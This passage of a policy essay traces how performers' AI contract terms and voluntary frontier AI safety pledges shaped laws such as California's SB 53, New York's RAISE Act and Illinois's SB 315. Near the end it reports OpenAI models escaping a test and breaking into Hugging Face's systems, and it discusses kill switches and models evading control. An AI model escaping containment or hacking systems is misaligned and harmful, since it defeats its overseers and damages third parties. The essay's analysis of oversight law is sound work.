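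They also do not stop an employer from turning away a performer who refuses to be replicated. In SAG-AFTRA's *Instagram Live Q & A on AI*, the union told members that its own contract still let producers make a scan a condition of the job, though they now had to give notice. TheWrap's *California Senate Passes AI Protection Bill Endorsed by SAG-AFTRA* found it unclear whether AB 2602 would change that, and the enacted text does not expressly do so. Consent obtained this way is informed, but a newcomer who needs the work may not feel free to refuse.

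AB 2602 may be stricter than the union contracts for some employers. The contracts exempt familiar techniques in animation and computer-generated imagery, but AB 2602 does not, so the Joint Policy Committee warned that companies outside the union agreements might face tighter limits than companies inside them. This gives companies a modest reason to sign with the union.

The statutes also avoided a mistake in the 2023 contract, which had a gap over replicas made without a scan until the actors closed it in 2026. The statutes never had this gap because they define a replica by its resemblance to a person, not by how the producer made it. But statutes don't expire. The actors could narrow their exception for digital alterations when the contract came up for renewal, while legislators in California and New York have no deadline that forces them to reconsider theirs.

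### Replicas as property

A second group of laws gives people rights against strangers as well as those who hire them. These laws grew mostly out of the right of publicity, which bars using a person's name or face commercially without permission. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, signed in March 2024, added voice to the name, photograph and likeness that state law already treated as a person's property. Companies can also be liable under the act for supplying software designed mainly to make unauthorised copies of a person's voice or likeness.

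California's AB 1836, which the governor signed alongside AB 2602, covers digital replicas of deceased personalities. Anyone who makes or distributes one in a film or recording without the rights holder's consent owes $10,000 or the actual damages, whichever is greater. News, parody, scholarship and documentaries are exempt. SAG-AFTRA sponsored this bill too, but the studios opposed it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed the MPA among the bill's opponents in the summer of 2024, after the association had dropped its opposition to AB 2602. Opponents told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the bill threatened free expression, and in response its author narrowed the definition of a replica and added exemptions. New York has had a law on dead performers since 2021 and widened its definition of a replica in December 2025, according to the law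 firm MSK.

The federal NO FAKES bill would extend the property right to everyone in the country. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office announced the current version on May 20, 2026, in *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026). People could sue anyone who produces or distributes an unauthorised replica (Donaldson, 2026). Online platforms would have to take down unlicensed replicas, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

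Part of the bill resembles the replica contract laws. According to the Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)* (2026), a licence would have to be written, describe the intended uses specifically, and last no more than ten years during the person's life. The ten-year limit is stricter than AB 2602, which lets a represented performer sign away a replica permanently. *Proposed Federal Act Would Protect Individuals Against AI-Generated Fakes* (Cole and Borchard, 2026) quotes the bill's definition of a replica, which also closely matches California's final wording, including the phrase "highly realistic electronic representation". Since the 2026 bill revises earlier ones, the match does not establish which legislature borrowed from the other.

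The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by a unanimous voice vote on June 18, 2026. The last step the Free Speech Coalition records is the bill's placement on the Senate's calendar on June 24, where it could await a floor vote. Several senators let the bill through despite doubts. Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* names Ted Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt as raising First Amendment concerns. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Trendacosta (2026) argues in *Tell Congress* that the bill misses the real privacy harms of replicas and would add another layer of internet censorship. A platform that risks liability for leaving a video up has good reason to remove lawful parody along with unauthorized replicas.

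### Nurses, truck drivers and dockworkers

Performers' contracts cover consent, notice and reserving some work for people. Similar rules exist or have been proposed in jobs where a failure can injure someone, but the evidence that they came from Hollywood is weak.

Dockworkers won limits on port automation before the Hollywood guilds had AI clauses, so those clauses could not have been the template. The dockworkers' 2018 master contract for the American East and Gulf coasts already barred fully automated terminals and equipment, defined as working without human interaction, and the 2025 renewal kept the ban. In trucking, California legislators introduced a bill in January 2023 to require a trained human in heavy autonomous trucks. The Teamsters union backed it, but the governor vetoed it that September. The bill also predated every guild clause on AI, the first of which came with the directors'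 settlement in June 2023.

*Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace*, from the Communications Workers of America (CWA), a union that promotes AI laws in many states, is a list of criteria and examples rather than a draft law. The criteria include disclosure when software makes or assists employment decisions, tests for bias, human review on request, a clear way to appeal against dismissals, schedules and discipline, and a ban on using such software against union organisers.

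None of this uses the guilds' wording. The union credits its principles to a presentation by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, and points legislators to bills from Colorado and Massachusetts and to drafting projects at the University of California, Berkeley, and Consumer Reports. The measures closest to the Hollywood agreements reserve certain work for people. They include a California law on community college teachers and a 2023 Maine bill on care in health settings. The directors' side letter has the same purpose, but anyone worried about replacement could have thought of such a rule independently.

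The document doesn't mention nurses' or truck drivers' agreements, but that is not evidence that those agreements lack AI clauses, because it is a guide to legislation and not a survey of union contracts. The document does suggest that CWA did not see the guild contracts as a source for general workplace laws.

In November 2025, Harvard's Center for Labor and a Just Economy reviewed state options on workplace AI. It described New York and Oklahoma proposals modelled on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, whose principles include notice, explanation and a human alternative to automated decisions. The White House published the Blueprint in October 2022, before the Hollywood strikes, so human review in state bills has a documented source other than a guild contract.

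The centre also describes a 2025 partnership between Pennsylvania and a union of state workers who deliver social services and benefits. A board of workers oversees the state's use of generative AI. A wrong decision in this work could leave a family without food or medical help, so the stakes are higher than in most replica disputes. The board resembles the regular AI meetings that Hollywood writers won in 2023, but joint committees are an old practice in labour relations, so this is convergence at most.

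| Later rule | Link to the guild contracts | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2602 | Same phrases, and staff name the contract as their source | Verbatim reuse and a drafter's statement |
| Illinois and New York replica contract laws | Same phrases, adopted soon after California | Verbatim reuse, carrier uncertain |
| Licence terms in NO FAKES | Similar demand for specific uses | Structural resemblance |
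| CWA's criteria and Pennsylvania's worker board | Human review and oversight by workers | Convergence |
| Port automation ban and human-driver bill | Limits on automation | None, because both are older |

Politics may explain why the wording spread easily among performers but no further. In 2022, Kalra had tried to limit employers' use of AI to monitor and manage workers generally. He says unions supported that bill, while insurers, grocers and bankers helped block it. The performers' bill affected fewer industries, and the industry it affected most had already accepted its central phrase in a contract.

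No known source traces guild language into a rule on catastrophic AI risk. The union CWA comes closest by listing California's SB 1047, a frontier AI bill on severe risks that the governor vetoed in 2024, as a good example for workers. CWA praises the bill's safety measures, outside audits, whistleblower protections and "kill switch", but none of these comes from a performer's contract.

### Consent and harm to third parties

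The guild clauses may also be poor models for such rules. Consent protects an actor because she is the one who stands to lose. If she understands how a studio will use her face and still agrees, the law has little reason to interfere. But a truck driver who agrees to work with an autonomous system cannot accept the risk for the family in the next car, and a nurse cannot waive a patient's interest in a correct dose. If a frontier model helped someone make a weapon, there would be no practical way to get the potential victims' consent beforehand.

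Property rights do not solve this, even though they bind people who never signed a contract. They apply only when someone has copied an identifiable person's voice or face, and they mostly provide money after the harm. A minimum award of $10,000 may deter a film company, but it has little effect where the damage would exceed anything the company responsible could pay.

A defender of the guild model could reply that consent is only one part of it. A company that must describe intended uses in specific terms has to decide what a system is for, and others can then check how it is used against that description. Workers with a right to notice and discussion may also protect the public, since a nurse is often the first to see that a dosing program is wrong. These are fair reasons to copy the notice and human-decision clauses without the consent clause.

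But it depends on workers' interests matching those of the people at risk, and they sometimes differ. A port union might resist a remote-controlled crane that would prevent injuries, because the crane would also eliminate jobs. A worker may also accept an unsafe system in return for better pay. AB 2602 has a milder form of this weakness, since it treats any union agreement that expressly addresses replicas as sufficient protection, whatever its terms. Leaving those terms to the union is defensible for a performer's own likeness, but a rule on severe risks would need a standard that the company and its workers could not bargain away.

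## From voluntary company pledges to California's frontier AI law

SB 53, the California law that New York's governor proposed to copy, requires each large AI developer to write its own safety framework and lets the state fine a developer that breaks it. Legislators took this approach from the companies, which had been writing such frameworks since 2023. The first company framework and a 2024 international pledge both included a promise to stop if a model became too dangerous, but SB 53 does not require developers to do so.

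### Eight pledges to the White House

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out in full the eight voluntary commitments that seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made in July 2023. President Biden's administration had brokered them. The companies promised to red-team new models, deliberately trying to elicit harmful behaviour, with particular attention to weapons, hacking and self-replication. They would share information about dangers with governments and each other, reward outsiders who found flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, and publish what each model could and could not do. They would also guard their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to run it. Finally, they pledged to research social harms and to use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

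The pledges applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, and they did not commit companies to any particular response if a test went badly. Fortune (2023) noted that some called for outside oversight without naming an auditor or anyone who would hold the companies to account. Unlike the actors' contract, the pledges were designed as a template for later rules. The White House described them as "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to follow them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

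### A promise to pause

ARC Evals, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and now calls itself METR, supplied the missing consequence. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) credits the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the design. Under a responsible scaling policy, a developer states which dangerous abilities its present safeguards can handle and tests its models for abilities beyond those. If it finds any, it stops building or releasing more capable models until its safeguards can handle them. METR also wanted outsiders to be able to check whether the developer was keeping its word.

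Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023, with advice from ARC Evals. The policy sorted models into AI safety levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs (Anthropic, 2023). Level 2 covered the models that existed at the time. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself without human help. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to secure the weights well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them. Before releasing the model, it had to have experts test it and confirm that they could not get serious help with catastrophic misuse. If Anthropic could not meet these conditions in time, it would pause.

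Anthropic built a safety margin into the tests. It would run them each time a model's effective computing power, a measure that also counts improvements in method, had grown fourfold. It aimed to set the warning threshold at one-sixth of the level it considered dangerous. A model just under the threshold at one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still be below the dangerous level.

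Anthropic also planned for false alarms. If it decided a test had been too cautious, it could write a new one and resume training, but only after it revised the public document and its board approved the revision.

Some of the wording came from the White House pledges. Anthropic's promise of "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it" repeats the White House text verbatim. Anthropic acknowledged the source by describing its security measures as in keeping with the commitments it had made earlier that year.

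OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). METR put forward the floor hypothesis two years before California's law. It hoped that companies' experience with these policies would give regulators a starting point, but it did not expect regulators to simply copy the policies, because people outside the companies would probably want higher standards than developers had set for themselves.

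### Seoul turns the policy into a joint pledge

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations, including Meta, Samsung, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The number later reached 20, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. CSIS thinks the text was probably negotiated with the companies over several rounds in the weeks before the summit.

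The commitments, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, required each company to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The company had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it had chosen them, and take advice from its home government where appropriate. If it could not keep the risk below a threshold, it committed not to develop or deploy the model. The commitments extended the structure of the company policies to competitors that had no such policy.

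The Seoul text also repeats the eight White House pledges almost word for word. Both documents contain the promise to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". One of the small changes is from "society's greatest challenges" to "the world's greatest challenges".

Companies could change their approach later if they publicly explained why. This was sensible for a voluntary pledge in a young field. California's SB 53 contains a similar clause, even though it is a law.

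### The bill that failed

SB 1047, California's first attempt at a binding law, went well beyond the pledges. The bill, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have required developers to write a safety protocol, assess the harm a model could do and take steps to reduce it. According to CSIS, every text in its comparison shares those duties. The bill's most disputed addition was the "kill switch", a requirement that developers be able to completely shut down a model, its copies and lightly modified versions if the model passed certain risk thresholds. The bill would also have required developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

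The bill would also have placed duties on companies that did not build models. Cloud providers would have had to find out who was renting their computers, and auditors would have had obligations of their own. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) add in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that critics objected to new liability for harms caused by AI. Experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

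Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, also covers only models above a very high threshold of training compute, and it reserves its heaviest duties for companies with large revenues. The main concession to his objection is an annual review of those definitions from 2027. SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's kill switch, duties on cloud providers and new liability, so how much SB 1047 required seems to have mattered more than its focus on large models.

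Along with the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from outside experts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended transparency, whistleblower protections and independent testing of models. SB 53 cites the report in its opening findings. Phillips-Robins and Singer, one of the report's lead writers, describe the new law as a lighter and more flexible framework that companies can fill in as they establish good practice.

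### The European version

The European Union worked in the opposite order, passing a binding law before settling the details. According to CSIS, the EU's AI Act gives developers of the most powerful models four main duties: evaluating the model, assessing and reducing risks, reporting incidents, and maintaining cybersecurity. The Act describes these duties in broad terms, and the voluntary 2025 Code of Practice explains how companies can meet them.

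Independent experts led the working groups that drafted the code, with companies and civil society groups taking part. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who had publicly supported SB 1047, chaired the group on technical risk mitigation. The code requires outside evaluation of models. Industry representatives said this went beyond the Act, and Bengio replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final text kept the requirement but exempts a company if its model resembles one already known to be safe or if the company cannot find qualified evaluators.

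The code also covers more kinds of harm than any American state law, including large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Its deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the type of harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, for instance, and ten days to report a death.

### What SB 53 requires

Wiener also authored SB 53. A California Legislature analysis lists three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, as the source of the bill. Anthropic also tried to shape the debate. In 2025 it published a Frontier Model Transparency Framework, a short set of disclosure duties that it offered to legislators at any level of government. CSIS classes the framework and the Seoul commitments as the lightest of the texts it compared, and found that only the framework omitted measures to protect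 models from theft. SB 53 includes such measures, so it goes further than Anthropic's proposal on that point. Anthropic (2025) still endorsed the bill, saying that its requirements would "formalize practices" that many frontier companies already followed.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), the enacted text, places its main duty on "large frontier developers", which have annual revenues above $500 million. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

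The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten topics. They include the thresholds it uses to recognise dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, the security of its unreleased weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company before release. SB 53 sets the topics but leaves the content to the developer. For example, a company must explain how it defines its thresholds, though the law sets no level for them, and must describe its use of outside assessors without being required to hire any.

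Three further duties generate information for the state and the public:

- **Model reports.** When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use.
- **Incident reports.** Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.
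- **Whistleblowing.** A company may not punish covered employees who report a violation or a substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

The whistleblower section protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer with other duties who noticed such a risk would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes this narrow scope to late amendments. SB 1047 would have covered contractors and subcontractors too.

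Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. That cap is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold and a much smaller share for the biggest developers, so bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent.

| Text | Who wrote it | What it added | If a company breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Biden administration with seven companies | Testing and public reporting | No penalty |
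| Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | Anthropic, advised by ARC Evals | Thresholds and a promise to pause | Internal oversight only |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | British and South Korean governments, probably in negotiation with companies | The same promise from many companies | No penalty |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Expert-led working groups | Outside evaluation and wider harms | Voluntary to sign, but it spells out duties in a binding law |
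| SB 53, September 2025 | Wiener, with three advocacy groups | Enforcement of the company's own framework | Up to $1 million per violation |

### Moving the threshold

Suppose a large developer's framework forbids releasing any model that lets novices complete more than 20% of a set of weapons-related laboratory tasks, unless the company has added strong safeguards. The developer's newest model lets them complete 30%, and the safeguards are not ready. Releasing the model now would violate the framework, and the attorney general could seek a penalty.

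On March 1 the company raises its limit to 40%. It releases the model on March 2 and publishes the revised framework with a justification by March 31. SB 53 permits this. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it does not need approval or have to give advance notice. The law sets no standard for the reasons, so competition from a rival would be a valid justification under its text.

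The company would still face some constraints. It must publish a summary of its test results when it releases the model, so readers could learn of the 30% score unless the company redacted it on a ground the law allows, such as public safety. It may not make a materially false statement about the risk. If its framework promises that the board will approve every change, skipping the board would be a violation. The law does not specify which version binds the company between March 1 and the date of publication, so the attorney general could argue that the published 20% limit was still in force when the model was released.

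SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish a change to its safety framework. This is weaker than Anthropic's 2023 policy, which required the company to update the public document before a change took effect. Allowing revisions is reasonable, because developers keep learning about their models and a company that could not revise its framework would have good reason to promise as little as possible. But legislators could have allowed revisions and still required a company to announce them before releasing the model concerned.

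### Anthropic's 2026 revision

Anthropic has loosened its framework since SB 53 passed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 (February 2026) dropped that language and moved a security standard meant to stop theft by hostile states from the company's own commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. One executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (TIME, quoted in Semafor).

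Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added public risk reports every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as nonbinding. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise that the company would not keep. They point out that since its second version the policy had contained an escape clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without such safeguards. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything.

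SB 53 gave California little say over changes to Anthropic's voluntary policy. Anthropic publishes a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet the law, so it could rewrite the voluntary policy without necessarily changing the document the state can enforce. The attorney general might argue that the voluntary policy also fits the law's broad definition of a framework. Unless that argument succeeds, a company can keep its ambitious promises out of the enforceable document.

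The pledge to pause may also have mattered less than its supporters hoped. In April 2026, two months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic offered its Mythos model only to vetted organisations, rather than the public, because the model was so good at finding security flaws. CSIS considers this consistent with the Seoul commitments, but stresses that no authority could have forced Anthropic to withhold the model and that another company might have decided differently.

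Williams and Freund worried that other developers would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. They counted 11 other companies with similar frameworks, many modelled on Anthropic's.

### Two early tests of the law

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as a possible violation of SB 53. If the allegation is correct, this is the kind of breach the law handles best, because OpenAI would have failed to do what it promised in its own documents.

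Earlier that year, OpenAI's models had escaped a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply to the hack, and that Wiener considers the omission a mistake. The law's definitions help explain why it did not apply. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A hack that hurts nobody counts only if it does more than $1 billion in damage, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. Singer and Phillips-Robins had noted in 2025 that earlier drafts of the bill set a much lower threshold for reporting.

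California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents in November 2026. He accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). He also calls OpenAI a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026), using a legal doctrine far older than any AI law.

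### Whether companies kept the earlier pledges

SB 53 is based on the view that voluntary frameworks were a good start but too uneven to rely on, and there is decent evidence for this. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories of the White House pledges. They broke the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently answered every question for each company (480 answers in total), using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the answers and settled the rest with their co-authors.

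The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple, which signed a year later than most, scored lowest with 13%. The first group of companies to sign averaged 69%, and the second group averaged 45%. The companies failed most clearly on the pledge about model weights, the sentence that later drafters copied most closely. Eleven companies showed no evidence of keeping any part of it. The paper gives the average score for this pledge as both 17% and 22.9%, but the individual scores match only 17%.

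These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company may protect its model weights well but say nothing about it, partly for security reasons. Scores can also be misleadingly high. Most companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, many of them because they make no models that generate either. The study also cannot show whether the pledges changed anything, since companies may have taken credit for things they would have done anyway. The scores are still fairly damning as a measure of what the public can verify, because nobody can hold a company to a pledge without evidence of what it has done.

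Evidence on the Seoul commitments is more limited but points the same way. The Midas Project graded companies on how well they had kept these commitments. According to CSIS, only Anthropic did relatively well, with a B–, while the other leading developers received a C or worse. CSIS also cites SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management more generally and gave the top company 34%.

### Copying or growing together

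CSIS compared nine texts: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU code, the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's proposal. All nine require a developer to have a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess a model's risks and reduce them. They differ in scope. SB 1047 extended to cloud providers and auditors, whereas SB 53 covers only developers. The European rules also apply to smaller models. American bills generally define a catastrophe by a high number of deaths or a billion dollars in damage, while the EU also counts violations of rights and serious environmental harm.

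CSIS concludes from a handful of bills that the most demanding state proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. There is at least one partial exception, since Illinois has approved a bill that requires outside evaluation. California's SB 53 fits the pattern. Legislators added an outside evaluation requirement to the bill in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote.

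Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta, who made the comparison, describe a "coevolution" in which the same people worked on several texts at once between late 2023 and 2025. They do not think the similarities come mainly from one government copying another. Bengio supported SB 1047 and then helped lead the work on the EU code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, co-wrote the California expert report, was vice-chair of the EU code's transparency group, and helped score the White House pledges. The same few companies and many of the same civil society groups took part on both sides of the Atlantic.

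The common-cause explanation is persuasive for the EU code and SB 53, but less so for the earlier steps. The Seoul commitments copy whole phrases from the White House text. California's legislature also knew that SB 53 borrowed from the companies' frameworks, and it gave its reason for making the practice compulsory. The law's findings state that major developers had "already voluntarily established" published frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public.

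### Did the pledges make the law possible, or limit it?

The failure of SB 1047 supports the argument that the pledges made SB 53 possible. SB 1047 would have imposed duties that no major developer had accepted, and it was vetoed. SB 53 built on documents that companies already published, and it became law a year later with the support of one of those companies. In the terms of Braun and Gilardi's inequality, existing frameworks made the new rule cheaper to administer and more likely to pass. SB 53 also added penalties, incident-reporting duties and whistleblower protections that the Seoul commitments lacked, so it was a clear gain if the realistic alternative was another veto.

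On the other reading, the companies' practice became the most that legislators could require. Drafts of SB 53 contained stronger terms, including outside evaluation and a lower threshold for reporting incidents, but the legislature cut them. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. That meets part of the test for a ceiling, but not the hardest part, because the companies might have fought compulsory evaluation just as hard without a voluntary framework. SB 1047 also fits this reading poorly, since legislators passed it a year after the White House pledges and it went far beyond them, although the governor vetoed it.

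SB 53 also leaves out a promise that twenty companies had made in Seoul, not to deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds. If industry practice alone had limited what the law could require, California could have included that promise. CSIS thinks provisions of this kind were probably dropped because of industry opposition and a concern that they were too prescriptive. Companies had less to fear from the promise when breaking it carried no penalty. A developer that includes such a promise in its SB 53 framework is bound by it, but only until it publishes a different framework.

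The pledges probably helped get the law passed. The law is stronger than the pledges because it makes a company answerable for its framework, but weaker because it leaves out the one commitment that could have stopped a dangerous release. Whether the law stays this way depends partly on the companies. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face hack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

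## California's frontier law in New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a frontier bill, the RAISE Act, on June 12, 2025, three months before California's legislature finished work on SB 53. The RAISE Act's wording drew much more on SB 1047, the stricter Californian bill that Governor Newsom had vetoed in 2024. When Governor Hochul rewrote the act that December, she in effect replaced SB 1047 with SB 53 as its template. Illinois started from SB 53 in 2026 and added a mandatory outside audit, which legislators in California and New York had written into bills and then removed.

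### The bill New York passed

Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025. That first version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), shares whole sentences with the California Legislature's *SB 1047*. Both bills direct judges to "disregard corporate formalities" when a developer has arranged its companies to escape liability, and both require test records with "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". They also forbid a developer to release a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The New York bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from serious crimes that a model commits with little human involvement.

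By the June vote, legislators had removed the bill's annual outside audit and its whistleblower protections. They had also replaced the percentage caps on penalties with fixed ones. The March version capped a first penalty at 5% of what the developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models, and later penalties at 15%. The version that the New York State Senate passed set the caps at $10 million and $30 million. The caps are the same in both versions for a developer that has spent $200 million on this computing, but for one that has spent $1 billion, the cap on a first penalty fell from $50 million to $10 million.

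The ban on unreasonably risky releases survived, as did a duty to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

### The December rewrite

The legislature did not send the bill to Hochul until December 9, according to Plural's record of the bill, *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models* (2025). She then had ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign it, veto it or agree on changes with its sponsors. Axios reported that she sent back her draft, with the whole act crossed out, on the day that period began.

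Her draft dropped the ban on risky releases and capped fines at $1 million. It also changed which companies had the main duties. The June text covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on training compute, while the draft used SB 53's test of $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up with a powerful model and few sales would therefore escape most of the law. The draft also removed a provision on distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output. Lapowsky explains that legislators had included it to reach companies such as China's DeepSeek.

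One of Lapowsky's unnamed sources saw little difference between this draft and a veto. Large developers already had to follow the same rules in California, so the draft would mainly let New York's attorney general sue them too.

The reasons for the rewrite are disputed. The technology industry had lobbied hard against the bill, but Lapowsky's sources said the draft went further than the local trade group, Tech:NYC, had asked, and that the group preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording. That same week, a political action committee funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began running ads against Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, who was running for Congress. One source guessed the ads had frightened the governor. Her spokesperson said campaign donations had no effect on her decisions.

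Hochul gave a legal reason. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her signing memorandum, in which she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Her objection does not explain the lower fines, but it is a fair criticism of the release ban, since the bill never defined an "unreasonable" risk and a company might have learned what it meant only in court.

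Talks seemed to reach a stalemate before the legislators won some concessions, which City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) lists. Companies would have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and would have to report once they reasonably believed one had occurred. They would also have to describe "in detail" in their safety frameworks how they "handle" each risk, while California requires them to describe only how they "approach" it. A new state office would oversee the law. Hochul signed the act on December 19 on the understanding that the legislature would pass these changes the following year.

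### What New York lost and kept

Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amendment, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the June text with California's structure and even copies California's findings on why the law is needed. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* treats the two states' required frameworks and transparency reports as identical, so the change from "approach" to "handle" may matter little in practice.

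| Point | As introduced, March 2025 | As passed, June 2025 | As amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Same | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Releases that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Maximum penalty | 5% of compute cost, then 15% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
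| Annual outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, with a 24-hour warning if danger is imminent |
| What counts as an incident | Evidence of increased risk | Evidence of increased risk, or actual critical harm | Mostly actual death, injury or catastrophic damage |
| State office with power to make rules | No | No | Yes |

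The audit requirement and the whistleblower section were dropped from New York's bill before the June vote, so the governor did not remove them. Some later accounts get this wrong. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026), for example, says New York passed an audit requirement that negotiators then stripped out. New York adopted most of SB 53 but not its whistleblower protections, so its law is weaker than the California template on this point.

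The 72-hour deadline that legislators won back also applies to fewer events than it did in the June text. Under that text, a model acting without a user's request could count as an incident if the event gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk. New York now uses California's definition, which mostly covers harm that has already happened and so did not cover the Hugging Face hack. Had the June text been in force, it would probably have required OpenAI to report that hack within three days.

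The new office, part of New York's Department of Financial Services, may prove the more valuable gain. It can make rules and consider further reporting requirements without waiting for the legislature, and it charges large developers for its running costs. California's legislators had considered letting their attorney general adjust which developers SB 53 covered, but replaced that power with an annual report of recommendations. New York can therefore fix some gaps in the text it copied more easily than California can, though the office cannot use its power over reporting to restore the ban on risky releases.

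### Illinois combines the two laws

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state law built on "the same core regulatory template". The act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as the California and New York laws, and virtually the same definition of catastrophic risk.

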